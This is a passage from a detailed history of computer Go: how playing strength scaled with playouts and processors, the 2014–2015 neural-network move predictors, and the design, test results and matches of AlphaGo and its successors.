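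A likely reason for the exaggeration is that two versions of a program misjudge the same positions. The version with more playouts mostly just searches further ahead, which is enough to win most of the games. A different program also wins games by reaching positions that MoGo misjudges at any number of playouts.

Baudiš and Gailly (2012), in *PACHI*, did a similar study on the full board. They ran their program, Pachi, at between 15,625 and 8 million playouts per move against a version of Fuego that always ran 550,000, and played 5,000 games for each measurement. Pachi was about three stones stronger when both programs had the same time, so it played White, and a game counted as a win only if Pachi finished more than 50 points ahead. This kept the win rates in a range where differences could be measured.

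Pachi gained about 100 Elo points per doubling in the middle of the range and about 50 at the top, with no sign that the gains would stop. Baudiš and Gailly did not test beyond 8 million playouts because each game took more than nine hours, and 5,000 of them would have occupied one machine for over five years. Dailey had found gains of similar size, with a similar decline, using a different program, opponent and board. Grace later used both studies to estimate how much of Go's progress came from hardware. Extra playouts did not become less useful as programs improved. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that its program, an open reimplementation of one from DeepMind, gained about 200 points per doubling.

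Baudiš and Gailly also found that self-play exaggerated the gains, more than in Dailey's test. When Pachi went from one core to two, it gained 380 points against its one-core version but only 150 against Fuego. They called results from self-play alone "rather misleading" and urged other teams to test against a different program.

### Dividing a search among processors

Extra processors are harder to use than a single faster one, because each playout in a tree search changes the averages that determine where the next playout goes.

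The simplest solution is to keep the tree on one processor and use the others only for playouts. One processor follows the tree down to a new position, and then all of them play separate games from it at the same time. With eight processors, 8,000 playouts add only 1,000 positions to the tree. If the first two games show that the position is bad, the other six are mostly wasted. The search also can't continue until the longest game ends.

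Alternatively, each processor can grow its own tree with different random moves, and the program adds up the results for each first move at the end. The processors don't have to wait for one another, so the number of playouts rises in proportion to the number of processors. In *Go questions*, Shawul measured 4,989 playouts a second on one processor and 19,982 on four. But each tree is only as deep as one processor can make it.

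In the earlier example of a move that loses to only one of ten replies, a single tree brought Black's share of wins down to 1.5% after 10,000 playouts. A hundred separate trees of 100 playouts each use the same total, but their combined average is still 45%. Combining the trees reduces random error but does not make the search deeper. Shawul nevertheless used separate trees at first, because some papers reported that this gained about as much strength as more complicated methods.

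In the third method, all the processors work on one tree in shared memory. They tend to explore the same line of play, because the tree doesn't yet include the results of unfinished playouts. Programmers prevent this with a virtual loss, which counts each unfinished playout as a loss until its result is known.

Suppose move A has won 6 of 10 playouts, move B has won 11 of 20, and there is no exploration bonus. The first processor chooses A. One virtual loss lowers A's record to 6 of 11, or 54.5%, so the next processor chooses B, at 55%. Some processors therefore spend time on moves that a single processor would not have chosen. Pachi adds six virtual losses at a time, which spreads the processors more widely.

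Waiting for access to the shared tree can also slow the search down. Shawul reproduces Coulom's measurements for Crazy Stone. With a lock that let only one processor use the tree at a time, speed rose from about 22,500 playouts a second on one processor to 66,500 on seven, then fell to 59,200 on eight. Without the lock, eight processors ran 146,300 playouts a second, 6.5 times as many as one.

A well-implemented parallel search with one shared tree loses very little efficiency on the full board. Baudiš and Gailly found that Pachi on 22 cores was as strong as Pachi on one core given about 21.7 times as much time.

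The computers in a cluster have separate memories and have to share results over a network. Pachi's computers exchanged results only for the immediate candidate moves, so they searched nearly separate trees. Sharing deeper levels of the tree made the program weaker, which Baudiš and Gailly could not explain. To keep the computers from duplicating each other's work, Pachi started each one with some imaginary wins for a different selection of moves. Going from 2 computers to 64 then gained 200 Elo points against Fuego, compared with 160 without this change. That is 40 points per doubling, while doubling the playouts on one machine gained between 50 and 100.

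MoGo shared up to three levels of the tree over faster networks. In *Parallel algorithms* (2008), Teytaud called the results moderate with ordinary Ethernet, good on 9×9 with a fast network, and very good on 19×19.

### Clusters against people

The supercomputer matches do not show gains of this size. MoGo ran on 800 four-core computers when it beat Myungwan Kim, a professional 8 dan, with nine handicap stones in August 2008. That December, Crazy Stone beat Kaori Aoba, a professional 4 dan, with seven stones on an eight-core PC, according to computer-go.info. By Wedd's conversion rules, Kim counts as amateur 8⅔ dan and nine stones as 8½ grades, which puts MoGo at about 0.2 dan. Aoba counts as 7⅓ dan and seven stones as 6½ grades, which puts Crazy Stone at about 0.8 dan.

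MoGo had 400 times as many cores, or 8.6 doublings. Pachi gained 40 Elo points per doubling from extra computers. Even at that rate, MoGo's additional cores should have been worth about 350 points, yet the program on the PC comes out slightly ahead.

However, the win is only weak evidence of MoGo's upper limit, since the program may have been stronger than it needed to be to beat Kim. In September, running on 800 cores, it lost two games to him with a seven-stone handicap, which by the same rules suggests that it was below about 2.2 dan. In one of them it chased Kim's stones in a ladder from move 39 to move 73, although the stones had an extra liberty and the ladder could not work. MoGo could therefore have been a grade or so stronger than Crazy Stone, but probably not the several grades that 100 points per doubling would predict.

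Later games also show little connection between cores and results, though single games are not enough to establish how much the cores mattered. At Jeju Island in August 2009, Chou Chun-Hsun gave seven stones to Zen on 8 cores, Many Faces on 32 and MoGo on 640, and beat all three. At the same event, Fuego, on 80 cores, beat the amateur 6 dan Shen-Su Chang with four stones, while MoGo lost to Chang at the same handicap. But when MoGo played three 9×9 games against Catalin Taranu in March 2008, it won only the one in which its 256-core machine worked.

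KGS ranks give a better comparison, because the same program played many people while running on different machines. Pachi held a solid 1 dan with eight threads on a desktop processor and 3 dan on 64 computers with 22 threads each. It gained two grades from 176 times as many threads, or about 7½ doublings. Since KGS shows only whole ranks, the true gain could be anywhere from just over one grade to almost three. A member of the forum where topazg posted wrote that Many Faces was supposed to be 1 dan on an ordinary two-core machine and was 2 dan on KGS with about six times the power.

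Participants in the forum discussion had concluded that a doubling was worth about one stone, counting a stone as roughly 100 Elo points. But the number of Elo points in a stone depends heavily on the opponent. Baudiš and Gailly measured about 70 against Fuego, while Coulom put it at about 230 on KGS around 5 dan. If a doubling gains 100 points, it is worth 1.4 stones by the Fuego figure and 0.4 by the KGS figure. Pachi's ranks suggest that a doubling is worth about a quarter of a stone.

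Coulom explained the difference in his reply to Laskos in *Go questions*. He estimated that a doubling gained about 100 points on the full board against other programs, and probably less against people. In his experience, a gain against another Monte Carlo program was about half as large against GNU Go. He sometimes measured a 100-point improvement in Crazy Stone against programs but found almost none when the new version played on KGS.

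He expected that even a Crazy Stone a million times faster would not beat professionals. A millionfold speedup is 20 doublings, which would add 2,000 points at 100 points each, and he estimated the gap to professionals at five stones, or more than 1,000 points. His prediction therefore implied that each doubling would add, on average, not much more than 50 points against the best players, and perhaps much less. Much of this reduction probably comes from the positions that Huang and Müller tested, where global search seldom helps unless the playouts already handle the fight.

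Zen rose on KGS from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012. It played its matches in August 2009 on eight cores at 2.26 GHz, and in late 2012 its KGS account used 30 cores at 4 GHz. If the account ran on the eight-core machine in 2009, its processing power grew about 6.6 times in three years, or 2.7 doublings. That is worth less than one grade at Pachi's rate, and slightly more than one at 100 points per doubling and 230 per grade. Faster machines thus explain roughly one of Zen's four grades, and improvements to the program must explain most of the rest.

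### Tree search on the computers of 1993

The scaling studies also allow an estimate of how well tree search would have played in 1993, when Brügmann wrote Gobble. If processors doubled in speed every two years, there were 6.5 doublings between 1993 and 2006, a factor of about 90. At 100 Elo points per doubling, a tree-search program would have been about 650 points weaker on a 1993 machine than on a 2006 machine.

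This factor is close to the hundredfold gap in speed between the IBM workstation of Brügmann's time and the computer that ran Oleg around 2003. Brügmann's PC was about a thousand times slower than Oleg's computer, a gap of ten doublings, which would mean a loss of 1,000 points.

Dailey's ratings give a closer estimate for the 9×9 board. MoGo's programmers tested it in 2006 with 70,000 playouts per move, close to Dailey's level of 65,536. Halving that level 6.5 times, to match a computer 90 times slower, leaves about 720 playouts. With that many, the MoGo of 2008 would have been rated about 1620 against GNU Go alone, 180 points below GNU Go, and would have won about a quarter of the games. MoGo ran 4,300 playouts a second in 2007, so the slower computer would have needed about 15 seconds per move. MoGo would have been much stronger than Gobble, which needed handicap stones against an old version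 of Many Faces.

MoGo matched GNU Go at about 2,000 playouts, five doublings below the 2006 figure. By this reckoning, a computer from about 1996 would have been fast enough for tree search of this quality on the small board, ten years before programmers had it.

The full board needed much more computing. In 2007 Crazy Stone scored 57% against GNU Go with 128 minutes per game. If each doubling of computing speed is worth 100 Elo points, it would have scored about 2% on a machine seven doublings slower. Later programs needed less computing. In 2011 Pachi was stronger than GNU Go with 500 seconds per game on one thread, which corresponds to a little over two hours on a computer from 2003. Even with the methods of 2011, tree search on the full board would not have been practical in 1993 unless a game could last for days.

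These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The loss of 650 points is based on a constant gain per doubling, but the gains are larger at low numbers of playouts. In Dailey's main study, the same 6.5 doublings below 65,536 playouts accounted for about 1,030 points, and against GNU Go alone they accounted for about 700. The loss is also hard to express in grades, since 650 points equal nine stones at Fuego's rate and fewer than three at the KGS rate.

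However, a programmer in 1993 would have tuned the program for a slow machine. Baudiš and Gailly found that the best settings depend on the number of playouts. One of their additions to Pachi tracked how closely owning each point was linked to winning. In fast games it gained up to 69 Elo points when it took effect at a position after 192 playouts. In longer games it worked best when it took effect after 2,000 playouts, and it gained about 10 points.

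The estimate for the small board also assumes that the imaginary programmer of 1993 had all of MoGo's improvements up to 2008. In Gelly and Silver's tests, MoGo without its playout rules and RAVE won only 1.8% of its games against GNU Go, even with about four times as many playouts per move as the 1993 machine would have run. A programmer who had thought only of the tree search would have had a program that lost almost every game to an opponent of that strength.

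## Networks that predicted expert moves, 2014 and 2015

A neural network can represent a feature of a move that matters only in combination with another, which Coulom's pattern model could not. The network consists of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Suppose one input is 1 when an enemy group is in atari and another is 1 when a friendly group beside it is also in atari. A unit with two weights of 1 and a constant of −1 outputs 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Units in the next layer can use this combination as an input without a programmer having to specify it.

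### Convolutional networks

In a fully connected network, each unit has its own weight for every unit in the previous layer. If two successive layers each had 128 units for every point on the board, the connections between them would need more than two billion weights. In a convolutional network, a unit takes its input only from a small square of points, often 3×3, and the units at all 361 points share one set of weights, called a filter. A layer of 128 filters then needs about 150,000 weights. Image researchers use these networks because the same object can appear anywhere in a picture. Go shapes also work much the same way all over the board, except near the edge, so what the network learns from a cut in one corner applies in the others.

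Each layer widens the area of the board that can affect a unit. If the first layer has 5×5 filters and the rest 3×3, a unit in the first layer depends on points up to two lines away, a unit in the second on points up to three, and a unit in the twelfth on points up to thirteen. Early layers can therefore respond to small shapes and later ones to groups and their surroundings.

The last layer produces a score for every point, and the program raises e to each score and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Coulom's model ends with the same division, but its scores are plain sums of feature ratings. In training, the program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the expert's move more probable, and repeats this for millions of positions.

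### Small networks, 1994 to 2008

Researchers had tried neural networks in Go long before 2014. *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, 2001) describes a line of work, published from 1994 onward, in which networks shaped like the board learned to evaluate positions. *The Integration of A Priori Knowledge into a Go Playing Neural Network* (Enzenberger, 1996) introduced NeuroGo, which learned by playing against itself. According to *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014), NeuroGo with alpha-beta search equalled GNU Go on 9×9 and reached about 13 kyu on the full board. These networks evaluated positions and did not predict experts' moves.

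Clark and Storkey (2014) review earlier move predictors in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*. A 2003 network by van der Werf and others predicted 25% of professional moves and consistently lost to GNU Go. In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained convolutional networks with only two layers, typically fifteen 7×7 filters followed by one 5×5 filter. One of these predicted 34.6% of moves, about the same as Coulom's patterns, and averaging the predictions of several networks gave 36.9%. Without the previous moves as input, one network's accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8%.

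### Three larger networks

Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, gave their network eight 19×19 grids of numbers, or planes. Six marked each side's stones with one, two, or at least three liberties. One marked points where the ko rule forbids an immediate recapture, and one marked the edge of the board. They left out the previous moves because they feared the network would learn to play near the last move instead of judging the position. They forced the filters to be symmetrical because a mirrored position is essentially the same. In a smaller test network, this raised accuracy by nearly two percentage points.

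Chris Maddison, at the University of Toronto, worked with Sutskever, Aja Huang and David Silver at Google. They used games from KGS, although their abstract calls the games professional. Most dan-level games on KGS involve weaker dan players, so a network trained on all of them would mostly imitate weaker players, while training only on strong players' games would discard most of the data. They therefore added nine planes to the network's input to give the rank of the player to move. The network won 68% of its games against a fixed opponent when set to imitate a 9 dan, and 49% when set to imitate a 1 dan. They also tried symmetrical filters, which helped a three-layer network by one percentage point and made no real difference with six layers.

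Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu began the program Darkforest at Facebook's AI research laboratory in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) reports that they trained it to predict the next two or three moves, although it uses only the first prediction when it plays. Training it to predict more than one move raised its win rate against Pachi with 10,000 playouts per move by 10 to 15 percentage points.

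| | Clark and Storkey | Maddison and colleagues | Tian and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 81,000 professional; 86,000 from KGS | 160,000 from KGS | about 170,000 from KGS; about 80,000, mostly professional |
| Input planes | 8 | 36 | 21 or 25 |
| Layers | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Filters per layer | 32 to 64 | 128 | 384 |
| Moves predicted | 41.1% professional; 44.4% KGS | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| Training hardware | one GTX 780 graphics card, four days | 50 graphics processors | four K40m graphics processors, about two weeks |
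| Wins against GNU Go | 85% to 91% | 97% | 100% |
| Wins against Fuego | 12% to 14%, at 10 seconds per move | 12.5%, at 100,000 playouts | 89.7%, at 100,000 playouts |

None of these programs used search. Darkforest's playing results are from its strongest version, darkfores2, which was trained on the professional collection, while the 57.1% figure is from a network trained on KGS games.

Darkforest was only two percentage points more accurate than Maddison's network at predicting expert moves, but it won 73% of its games against Pachi with 100,000 playouts, compared with 11% for Maddison's, a difference of about 530 Elo points. Most of this improvement probably came from Darkforest's larger size. When Tian and Zhu reduced it to about as many weights as Maddison's network, it won 43% or 56% of its games against Pachi with 10,000 playouts, depending on whether Pachi could also think during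 its opponent's turns. Maddison's network had won 47%.

### Why a network could win without searching

The best published pattern-based predictor had reached 40.9% accuracy on KGS games, only 3.5 percentage points below Clark and Storkey's network. But pattern-based predictors had played weakly on their own, while the network easily beat GNU Go.

Clark and Storkey's KGS network predicted 44.4% of moves and won about 86% of its games against GNU Go. One of Maddison's three-layer networks, which was also given information about recent moves, predicted 48.0% but won only 62%. That extra information probably explains much of the difference. Players often answer close to the last move, so a network can predict well by favouring that area, without learning much about the position. Maddison and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and their largest network played well despite having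 the same input.

An expert's move reflects the expert's look-ahead, so a network trained on 27 million such moves can often choose the same move without looking ahead itself. It does not need to match the expert every time, because many positions have several good moves. Huang, a 6 dan player, matched the experts' moves in about 52% of a random sample, give or take nearly six percentage points. The expert's move was among the network's top ten choices 94% of the time.

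A network that matches most expert moves can still lose games by blundering on the others. A player who makes one losing blunder in every hundred moves has only about a 28% chance of playing the 125 moves of a typical game without one. Clark and Storkey's network sometimes ranked the expert's move below fortieth, which they doubted a strong human player would ever do. Maddison's network played as if it had misjudged whether large groups were alive. Tian and Zhu saw the same failure in Darkforest, which made good shapes over the whole board and then let a large group die in a race to capture. Darkforest also occasionally misplayed ladders, so Tian and Zhu had to add a separate ladder search. Maddison's network had an input plane for successful ladder captures.

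The tree-search programs that these networks rivalled were running short searches. On the full board, 10,000 playouts are fewer than 30 for each possible first move. Maddison's network won 47% of its games against Pachi when Pachi used 10,000 playouts, but only 11% when it used 100,000.

### Joining a slow network to a fast search

A network's probabilities are an obvious replacement for the learned patterns that Crazy Stone used to decide which moves to search. Clark and Storkey proposed running a network on a graphics processor beside a tree search to supply these probabilities, but networks were much slower than playouts. Maddison's search ran about 47,000 playouts a second, while the network took 0.15 seconds to evaluate a batch of 128 positions. Smaller batches took almost as long, because a graphics processor gains its speed by doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Even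 with full batches, the network could evaluate only about 850 positions a second, or one for every 55 playouts.

Maddison and colleagues let the search continue while the network worked:

1. The search adds new positions to the tree and puts each one in a queue.
2. When 128 are waiting, the program sends them to the graphics processor.
3. Playouts continue, guided in those positions by the program's ordinary rules.
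4. When the network's move probabilities arrive, the program stores them in the tree, and later playouts use them.

The search is rarely idle, but it runs about 7,000 playouts before each batch comes back. With 100,000 playouts per move, the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games.

Tian and Zhu made the search wait for the network instead, so that no position entered the tree without the network's suggestions. Darkforest kept only the most probable moves, adding them in order until their total probability passed 80% or it had a fixed number of moves, such as three or five. It then chose among them by UCT, ignoring the probabilities. To stop parallel searches from all following the same line, it added a small random amount to each win rate. The first version of Darkforest beat its own network in 85% of games with only 1,000 playouts per move. That is close to Maddison's 87%,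 and the number of network evaluations may have been similar, since at the speeds above Maddison's 100,000 playouts left time for about 1,800 evaluations.

Because the search waited for the network to evaluate positions, the graphics processors limited its speed. Four of them could evaluate about 640 positions a second, and Darkforest, running on one machine with four, completed 5,000 playouts in 8.8 seconds, or 570 a second. It was stronger in most tests when it considered fewer moves, because it searched the good ones more deeply. But a move that saves a group sometimes ranked outside the network's top three or five, and then the search could not find it. Search also helped stronger networks less. With 1,000 playouts and up to 20 candidate moves, darkfores2 with search beat the same network without search in only 63% of games.

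Better prediction did not help in the playouts. Tian and Zhu tried a fast set of local patterns that predicted 25% of expert moves, but it did worse than Pachi's hand-written rules. This agrees with Silver and Tesauro's finding that stronger playout moves can make a search weaker.

### Five dan and seven dan

On KGS, darkfores2 held a stable 3 dan rank without search. With 75,000 playouts per move on 44 graphics processors, Darkforest reached a stable 5 dan, as strong as the best programs the public could play against. Clark and Storkey had estimated their network's rank at 4 or 5 kyu from its results against other programs.

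A version of Tian and Zhu's program with 64 graphics processors came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016, behind Zen and DolBaram. They wrote that it would have come first if a bug in its time management had not made it lose to Zen from a winning position. The results in *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016) show that it also lost on time to DolBaram.

In the same month an experimental version of Zen, Zen19X, briefly reached 7 dan on KGS, reportedly because of neural networks (Brundage, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, March 2016). One of Zen's accounts had already reached 6 dan in March 2012, and *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (yoyoma, 2012) gives its record at the time as 7 wins in 14 rated games. Faster processors are unlikely to have caused the further rise. computer-go.info lists Zen19X with 20 cores at 3.1 GHz, compared with the 30 cores at 4 GHz that Zen used in late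 2012, although newer cores do more work per cycle.

The handicap that programs needed against top professionals also changed. In March 2016 Zen beat Kobayashi Koichi, a professional 9 dan, with three stones, which puts Zen at about 6½ dan by Wedd's rules. Darkforest lost to him at the same handicap. According to Uberdude's *Darkforest and Zen 3 stones vs Kobayashi Koichi 9p* (2016), Crazy Stone was also using a network to select moves by then.

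### What had changed since 2008

Both the idea and the game records predated these networks. Stern, Herbrich and Graepel had trained their pattern system on 181,000 games in 2006, more than Maddison's group used. The networks, however, were much larger. Maddison's smallest network, with three layers of 16 filters, predicted 37.5% of moves and won 3.4% of its games against GNU Go. The full network needed 80 to 90 times as much arithmetic per position and won 97%. Clark and Storkey wrote that running time was their main limit, and that more layers and filters almost always raised accuracy.

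Pascutto, in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, credits both graphics hardware and training methods from image recognition. Some of the methods he lists came too late for the networks of 2014, such as residual networks, whose layers add corrections to their input. Cazenave later used residual networks to reach 4 dan in *Residual Networks for Computer Go*. Clark and Storkey did use a newer type of unit that outputs zero for negative sums, but it was only slightly better than an older type, and ordinary gradient descent was enough for training.

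Image recognition may have contributed more by showing that large networks were worth the effort. If graphics processors doubled in speed every two years, Clark and Storkey's four days of training would have taken about a month in 2008 and more than five years in 1996. Enzenberger therefore could not have run the experiment, but Sutskever and Nair probably could have. Deep convolutional networks made their first major gain in image recognition in 2012, with work by Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Two years later Sutskever co-wrote Maddison's paper, and Clark and Storkey independently arrived at a similar design in the same month.

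Playing with a trained network takes far less computing than training it. If a 1996 machine was 512 times slower, as assumed above, Maddison's network would have needed between half a second and 80 seconds per move, depending on how much of the 0.15 seconds per batch was fixed overhead. The real figure would have been higher, because personal computers of the time had no comparable graphics processors.

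## AlphaGo and the trend before it

Darkforest and Zen used networks to suggest moves, but they still judged positions by playouts, which often got the life and death of large groups wrong. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, trained a second network to judge positions. In January 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reported that DeepMind's program AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other programs. AlphaGo was also the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap.

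### Two networks and a fast playout

AlphaGo's policy network was similar to Maddison's but larger, and several of the same people built it. It had 13 layers and learned from 28.4 million positions in games between KGS players ranked 6 to 9 dan. The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of moves in new games by averaging its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The version used in matches predicted 55.4% in under 5 milliseconds. With the slower version, AlphaGo won only 5% of its games against AlphaGo with the faster one.

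The group then improved a copy of this network by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each batch of 128 games the training program made the winners' moves slightly more probable and the losers' moves slightly less. After 1.28 million games, the copy beat the original more than 80% of the time. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts per move. The original still worked better inside the tree search. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people choose from a varied range of good moves, while the copy had learned to concentrate on one.

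AlphaGo's value network estimates who will win from a given position. Abramson had evaluated positions by averaging the results of random games, whereas the value network estimates the average result of games that the improved policy network would play against itself. It was nearly as accurate as playing out those games and used 15,000 times less computation.

The first attempt at training AlphaGo's value network failed. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share one result, so the network memorised the games. Its error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The group therefore had the policy networks play 30 million separate games and took a single position from each. After training on these positions, the value network's error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

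AlphaGo also kept playouts. A simple model based on small patterns chose each playout move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. It predicted only 24.2% of expert moves and used less hand-written Go knowledge than the playouts of Crazy Stone or Zen.

### How the search combined them

At each position in the tree, AlphaGo picks the move with the highest

Q + 5·P·√N / (1 + n).

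Q is the move's average result so far, with a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1. P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, n is the number of playouts that have included it, and N is the total number of playouts that have included any move from the same position.

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.20 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
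| C | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The next playout goes to B. If the averages stay as they are, C gets its first trial after about 600 playouts. A move to which the network gives a very low probability can therefore still be tried, but only later, whereas Darkforest excluded moves outside its network's first few choices.

When the search leaves the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the new position with the value network, plays one fast playout from it, and averages the two results. If the network's estimate is +0.3 and the playout ends in a loss (−1), the average is −0.35. AlphaGo adds a position to the tree and sends it to the policy network only after about 40 visits. It uses provisional probabilities from the pattern model until the policy network returns its own, so the playouts on ordinary processors (CPUs) never wait for the graphics processors (GPUs).

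AlphaGo did not use RAVE, progressive widening or an opening book. Silver and colleagues found that RAVE added nothing once a policy network supplied the starting probabilities.

### What each part contributed

The group tested AlphaGo's parts by removing one or two at a time and having the resulting versions play each other and older programs. Each version had five seconds per move on a machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs.

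| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2077 |
| Value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network only, without search | 1517 |
| Playouts only | 1457 |

On the same scale Crazy Stone had 1929, Zen 1888, Pachi 1298, Fuego 1148 and GNU Go 431.

The version with playouts only is the closest to the programs of 2007 to 2014, and it was about 470 points weaker than Crazy Stone. DeepMind's conventional search was therefore not especially strong, and the two networks together added 1,433 points to it. The value network adds 474 points if it is added last and 620 if first, while the policy network adds 813 if last and 959 if first. The order matters much less than in the invented example of a new program on a faster machine, and the policy network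 adds more in either order.

According to the ratings, AlphaGo without tree search did not outperform all existing programs, contrary to what Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote. The policy network alone won about 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. The version that beat the older programs without playouts still searched a tree.

### From one graphics processor to 280

A second set of tests varied the hardware, with two seconds per move.

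| CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

The range is nearly 1,000 points, but more than half of it comes from adding the second GPU. With only one GPU, 40 parallel searches shared a single processor for both networks, which was probably a bottleneck. From 8 GPUs to 280, AlphaGo gained about 54 points per doubling, not far from the 40 that Pachi had gained from extra computers.

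### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan living in France who had won the European championship three years running, played AlphaGo in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, according to Silver and colleagues, whose figures are more reliable than the conflicting ones on Wedd's pages. It won all five formal games, in which each player had an hour and then 30 seconds per move. It also won three of the five informal games, which were played at 30 seconds per move.

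Manning, the match referee, describes in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* a game in which AlphaGo gave away a large corner with a "particularly crass" move. Fan then threw the game away with an overplay and had to go for a walk to compose himself. Manning thought AlphaGo was stronger than Fan but doubted that it could match the world's best players.

The ratings support him. DeepMind anchored its scale to Fan's published rating of 2908, and the distributed AlphaGo came out 232 points higher, as eight wins in ten games would imply. Ten games against one person are weak evidence of where a program belongs on the human scale. Brundage put Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, at around 3500. On these numbers the October version would have won about one game in nine against him, so Silver and colleagues overstated its strength when they claimed it played at the level of the strongest human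 players.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives the version that played Lee an Elo rating of 3739 and the version that played Fan Hui 3144, a gain of almost 600 points in five months. DeepMind had enlarged the networks and trained them for longer. It had also retrained the value network on games that the whole program played against itself, rather than games played by the policy network alone. The new version ran on 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

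Move 37 of the second game became famous. According to *AI and Play, Part 2* (Hsu, 2020), commentators first took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and the move changed how people play.

### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a win over a professional was "at least a decade away". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, also thought the result had come about ten years early. Brundage disagreed the day before the Lee Sedol match, arguing that one has to allow for AlphaGo's hardware, data and team of 15 to 20 people before comparing it with programs by one or two programmers.

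The evidence for the ten-year forecast is weak. Silver and colleagues cite three works, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. The first two are older than Monte Carlo tree search, so they cannot show what anyone expected in 2015. The third is a *Wired* article in which Coulom made such a forecast. Brundage knew of no systematic survey, and Michael Bowling, who had led work on a program that essentially solved a form of poker, disagreed with Coulom. He told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

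Brundage also reports that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, the programmer of Aya, extrapolated the trend and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. Brundage doesn't give the data, but Zen's ranks on KGS lead to a similar answer. They rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 4 dan in 2011, or one and a half grades per year. By Wedd's rules the best professionals are at 9 dan, five grades higher, which Zen would have reached in about three years and four months at that rate. Yamashita's date of 2015 was a year early if programs passed the best humans with the Lee Sedol match. Grace dates this to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, which would make the prediction two years early.

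The later results suggest much slower progress. Zen beat a professional 9 dan with four stones in 2012 and with three in March 2016. At one grade every four years, the remaining two and a half grades would take ten years. Forecasts made in 2011 and early 2016 could therefore differ by a decade, even with the same method and the same programs. AlphaGo arrived roughly on the early trend and far ahead of the later one. The later trend had already begun to speed up before anyone outside DeepMind knew of AlphaGo, with Zen's experimental version reaching 7 dan in January 2016.

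Handicap games give an estimate of AlphaGo's lead without converting any ratings. Professionals who gave programs four stones between 2012 and 2015 won four games out of thirteen. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen after giving them four stones. It kept its komi, which Silver and colleagues estimate makes the handicap half a stone smaller. Some of the professionals were long past their best, and unlike AlphaGo's developers, they had no chance to practise against the programs. Still, AlphaGo seems to have been about four stones stronger than the programs of the day, a lead equal to three years' progress at the pace of 2009 to 2012.

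Brundage's strongest point concerns hardware. He noted that AlphaGo with one GPU would rate "only slightly higher" than Crazy Stone and Zen. It rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, which is worth roughly one KGS grade and means winning about 81% of games. The comparison is loose, because the older programs had five seconds per move and the one-GPU version had two. The one-GPU rating also comes only from games against other versions of AlphaGo, and such games tend to exaggerate differences. But Brundage's point depends on using a single GPU. With two, AlphaGo rated 809 points above Crazy Stone, and any serious hobbyist in 2015 could afford two GPUs, though not the 48 CPUs used with them.

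Hardware mattered a great deal, but the older programs could not have matched AlphaGo just by running on the same machines. Crazy Stone already ran on 32 CPUs, and forty times as much processing power, at 50 to 100 points per doubling, would have added perhaps 250 to 550 points, well short of what it needed. Darkforest, which had a policy network but no value network, held 5 dan on KGS with 44 GPUs, more than five times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo used.

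The other two adjustments explain less of AlphaGo's strength. Maddison's group and Darkforest's programmers had trained on just as many human games, but they lacked the 30 million games of self-play for the value network, which took a lot of research compute. The size of the team helps explain why the jump came in 2015 and not some years later. Brundage seems right that a trend set by people working alone or in pairs was a poor guide to what twenty specialists at Google could do.

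### AlphaGo Zero and KataGo

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It has a single network, which starts from random weights and gives both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. The program plays itself, running 1,600 simulations of tree search before each move. Training then moves the network's probabilities closer to the share of simulations each move received, and its estimate closer to the actual result. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone, training on its results improves the network, and a better network in turn improves the search.

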